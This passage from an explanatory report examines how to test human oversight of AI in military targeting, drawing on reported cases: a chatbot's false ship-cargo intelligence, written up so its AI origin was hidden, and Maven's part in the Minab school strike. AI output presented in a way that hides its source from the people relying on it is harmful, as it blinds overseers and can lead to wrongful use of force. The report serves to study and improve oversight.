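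Officers also have a reason to approve targets they doubt if rejecting a target requires a written justification and approving it requires one click. A testbed could measure the effects of quotas and approval rules by randomly assigning officers to work with or without a quota, and to justify either their approvals or their rejections. Until someone runs that experiment, quotas and orders are a plausible but unproven explanation for the Gaza reports. The six officers may also have been unusual, and the replica study may have made its participants more cautious than they would be at work.

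### The false report about a Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) describe an AI error that spread well beyond one operator in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September 2026. An intelligence report circulated across the US military in spring 2026 with the false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

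Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes CNN's account of how the claim arose. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst also had AI write this conclusion in the military's usual report format, which apparently made it look like conventional analysis. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.

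The analyst therefore relied on the chatbot, and the people planning the operation relied on the report. They could not judge the chatbot's reliability if they did not know that it had supplied the central claim. According to the CNN passage quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials discovered the use of AI and the mistake only when they examined the report more closely just before the planned operation. They caught the error by going back to the underlying intelligence, after the analyst and the military's reporting process had let it through.

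CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources. Central Command had no immediate comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. Feng (2026) notes in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* that CNN also could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The published accounts do not explain what prompted the second look. A rule may have required it, in which case the rule worked, though late. But if it happened only because one official was uneasy about boarding a Chinese ship, the next false report might get through.

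Most experiments on AI advice pair one person with one adviser, so they would miss this kind of failure. A testbed could reproduce it by giving planning officers a report with a false claim about a ship's cargo. Half of the officers would see a note that AI had identified the cargo, with a link to the manifest. Researchers would record how many opened the manifest and whether they did so before ordering aircraft into the air, because an error caught after that order has already created some danger.

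### AI in the war against Iran

The United States used AI far more widely in its campaign against Iran. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas) cites sources who said that language-model tools such as Anthropic's Claude sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders.

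It is much less clear how well people checked the output. The reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that the ability to cross-check them was eroding. Checking 5,000 targets for ten minutes each would take 833 hours, or 104 people working eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, four people could do it. Processing a target is not the same as approving a strike, so the number of approvals was lower, but a unit that adds targets without adding people still has to check each one faster or leave some unchecked.

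The most closely examined strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab on 28 February, the first day of the war. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States at fault by March, and sources told The Washington Post (2026) that an intelligence error on the target list probably caused the strike.

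The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's September account of the inquiry's findings. Satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground years before the attack. Some analysts had noticed, but the main targeting database still listed the site as a military facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* similarly describes a missed note from an analyst and systems that did not share information.

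Accounts of AI's part in the strike differ. In March, officials thought new technology was unlikely to have been a cause, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Former military leaders told Semafor (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that such a site would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance from intelligence and imagery, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. But Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, and that investigators listed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among the failures. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October.

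These accounts are compatible if Maven took the wrong classification from the database and passed it on. In that case, Maven based its recommendation on a record that people had failed to correct, rather than misreading an image. Operators would still have over-relied on the software if they accepted the recommendation without looking at recent imagery. Testbeds rarely include this kind of error deliberately. Researchers who test operators only with a faulty classifier will not learn whether they check the age and origin of the adviser's data.

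Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, a clearer warning would not have been enough. Laboratory tests usually measure whether an operator heeds an alert, but here senior officials reportedly chose to bypass the alerts. A useful test would include that choice, for example by giving a commander 200 targets with overdue checks and time to check only 50.

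Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). An AI checker could have identified the school if it compared the record with new imagery, but one that consulted the same database would have confirmed the mistake and given operators another reason to trust the record.

### What operational records can and cannot show

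Fielded systems can log far more decisions than any experiment, but each kind of record leaves out something that a testbed supplies.

| Record | What it can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals and overrides | How often operators agree with the software, and whether this changes over time | Whether they were right to agree |
| Decision times | Approvals too fast for anyone to have opened the evidence | What happened before the clock started, or on another screen |
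| After-action reviews | How a particular mistake passed through the organisation | How often similar mistakes went unnoticed |
| Strike assessments | Whether the weapon hit the chosen spot | Often, who was there and whether the target was valid |

Approval rates are even harder to interpret in the field than in a testbed, because nobody controls the software's error rate. Suppose two crews each approve 98 of 100 recommendations. The first crew's software made two errors, and the crew rejected both. The second crew's software made ten, and the crew rejected only two. The crews have the same approval rate, but their over-reliance rates (the share of wrong recommendations they approved) are 0% and 80%.

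Reviews also concentrate on strikes that went visibly wrong. If an operator rejects a launcher that the AI identified correctly, there is no strike to review, and the mistake may become known only if the launcher fires. Under-reliance therefore leaves less evidence than over-reliance, and a military that learns mainly from its reviews may conclude that its operators trust the AI too much without noticing that they also reject too many of its correct identifications.

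Even an assessed strike may have no reliable ground truth. A reviewer who compared the Minab strike only with the target database would have recorded a hit on a Revolutionary Guard facility. In other cases, the wreckage is in enemy territory, or nobody can establish whether a dead man was a fighter. Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking what the military learned, and people who leak an inquiry's findings may have reasons to blame the software or protect it.

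Outside researchers can still study the results of a campaign. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after the technology was introduced, with no evidence that the technology reduced it. This finding bears on promises that AI will make strikes more precise. But the increase could come from more strikes, looser rules or different targets as well as from the software, and researchers cannot tell from casualty data whether an operator accepted bad advice or made a separate mistake.

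The best remedy available to a military is a random audit, in which independent analysts re-examine a sample of both approved and rejected recommendations, using the original sources and without knowing what the operator decided. If they audited 300 of the 13,000 targets struck in the first month in Iran and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1%, which would still allow for up to about 130 wrongly chosen targets. Some cases would stay unresolved for lack of evidence. The auditors should report these separately, because counting them as correct would make the system look safer than the evidence shows.

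### Testing in stages

Neither a testbed nor a log is enough on its own, so a military can use them in turn. After laboratory tests with planted errors, it can run the software in "shadow mode", where the system processes real data but the people making decisions don't see its advice. This shows what mistakes the software makes in real conditions without letting them cause harm. Because operators don't see the advice, shadow mode can't test how they respond to it. The next stage is therefore an exercise where crews see the advice, including errors modelled on those from the shadow trial.

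Live use can then begin with one unit using the tool for one task, while a second team checks every recommendation against the sources. If the results remain good, the military can widen the use and have the second team check only a random sample. The military should write down beforehand what would make it stop using the tool, because a unit that depends on the tool will find reasons to keep it.

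Acceptance thresholds need a margin for chance. Suppose an army will accept an interface only if operators follow no more than 20% of wrong labels. Operators follow 15% of the wrong labels in a test that provides as much information as 120 independent responses to such labels. The upper limit with 95% confidence is about 20.4%, so the army has not shown that the interface meets its standard. The army also needs a limit on how often operators reject correct labels, because otherwise an interface could pass by making operators reject everything.

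Monitoring in service should look for changes over time as well as poor overall results. If the median decision time falls from 40 seconds to 8 over three months, operators may have become more skilled or may have stopped checking. An audit or a few planted errors in a training shift can show which. A useful log also records changes in staffing, quotas and approval rules, since any of these could alter how people use an unchanged interface.

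### When a better model makes the team worse

Operators need to be tested again when the model changes, even if the new model is more accurate. Suppose the old model was wrong in ten of every 100 recommendations and operators accepted 30% of those errors, or three per 100 recommendations. The new model is wrong in only five, but its errors look more plausible and operators accept 70% of them, or 3.5 per 100 recommendations. The team now makes more mistakes of the kind that cause wrongful strikes, even though the model's error rate has halved.

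Small technical changes can matter as much as a new software version. If an army lowers the confidence score required to put someone on a target list, the list grows and the added names are less certain. Operators who learned how often to doubt the old list will then trust the new one too much. Changing the model's input data, or giving a chatbot a new prompt that makes it write more confidently, can also lead operators to trust the output too much.

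### What test rules require

US law defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for typical military users. A developer's benchmark scores therefore cannot replace a test with soldiers or analysts. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which covers how people and software work together.

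The requirements for weapons are more specific. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive also requires new testing after changes to the system's operating state, such as those caused by machine learning. But it mostly doesn't cover software that only gives advice and isn't part of a weapon. The chatbot in the ship case could have led to an armed boarding without being subject to these rules.

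Allied rules are broader and less specific. NATO's 2021 principles for responsible use of AI call for testing and assurance throughout a system's life. Britain's JSP 936, issued in November 2024, applies to AI across defence, including software that is not a weapon, and builds on principles that require the relevant people to understand a system and its output. None of these documents sets a maximum rate at which operators may accept wrong advice, so a project team can comply by studying operators without showing that they catch errors.

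The American offices that would apply such rules have meanwhile been cut or moved. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees tests of major systems, to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support. He said this would remove duplication with the services' own testers. The order did not change the legal duty to test, but it left fewer people to examine whether a service's test was realistic, and human trials need more design work than running the software on stored data. In August 2025 the Pentagon also moved its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which had produced guidance on testing AI, under its research and engineering chief.

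In the defence authorisation act of December 2025, Congress directed the department to form a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. In September 2026, CNN reported, citing Schuler, that military organisations still used different systems and safety procedures and had no single standard for verifying AI output.

Frequent model updates make this harder. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 aimed to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Recruiting 80 analysts for a full comparison would be difficult in that time. Testers could instead run the old and new models on the same stored cases and show a smaller group of operators only the cases where the advice or its wording differs. If the operators accepted the new model's errors more often than the old model's, the military could keep using the old model while it arranged a full test.
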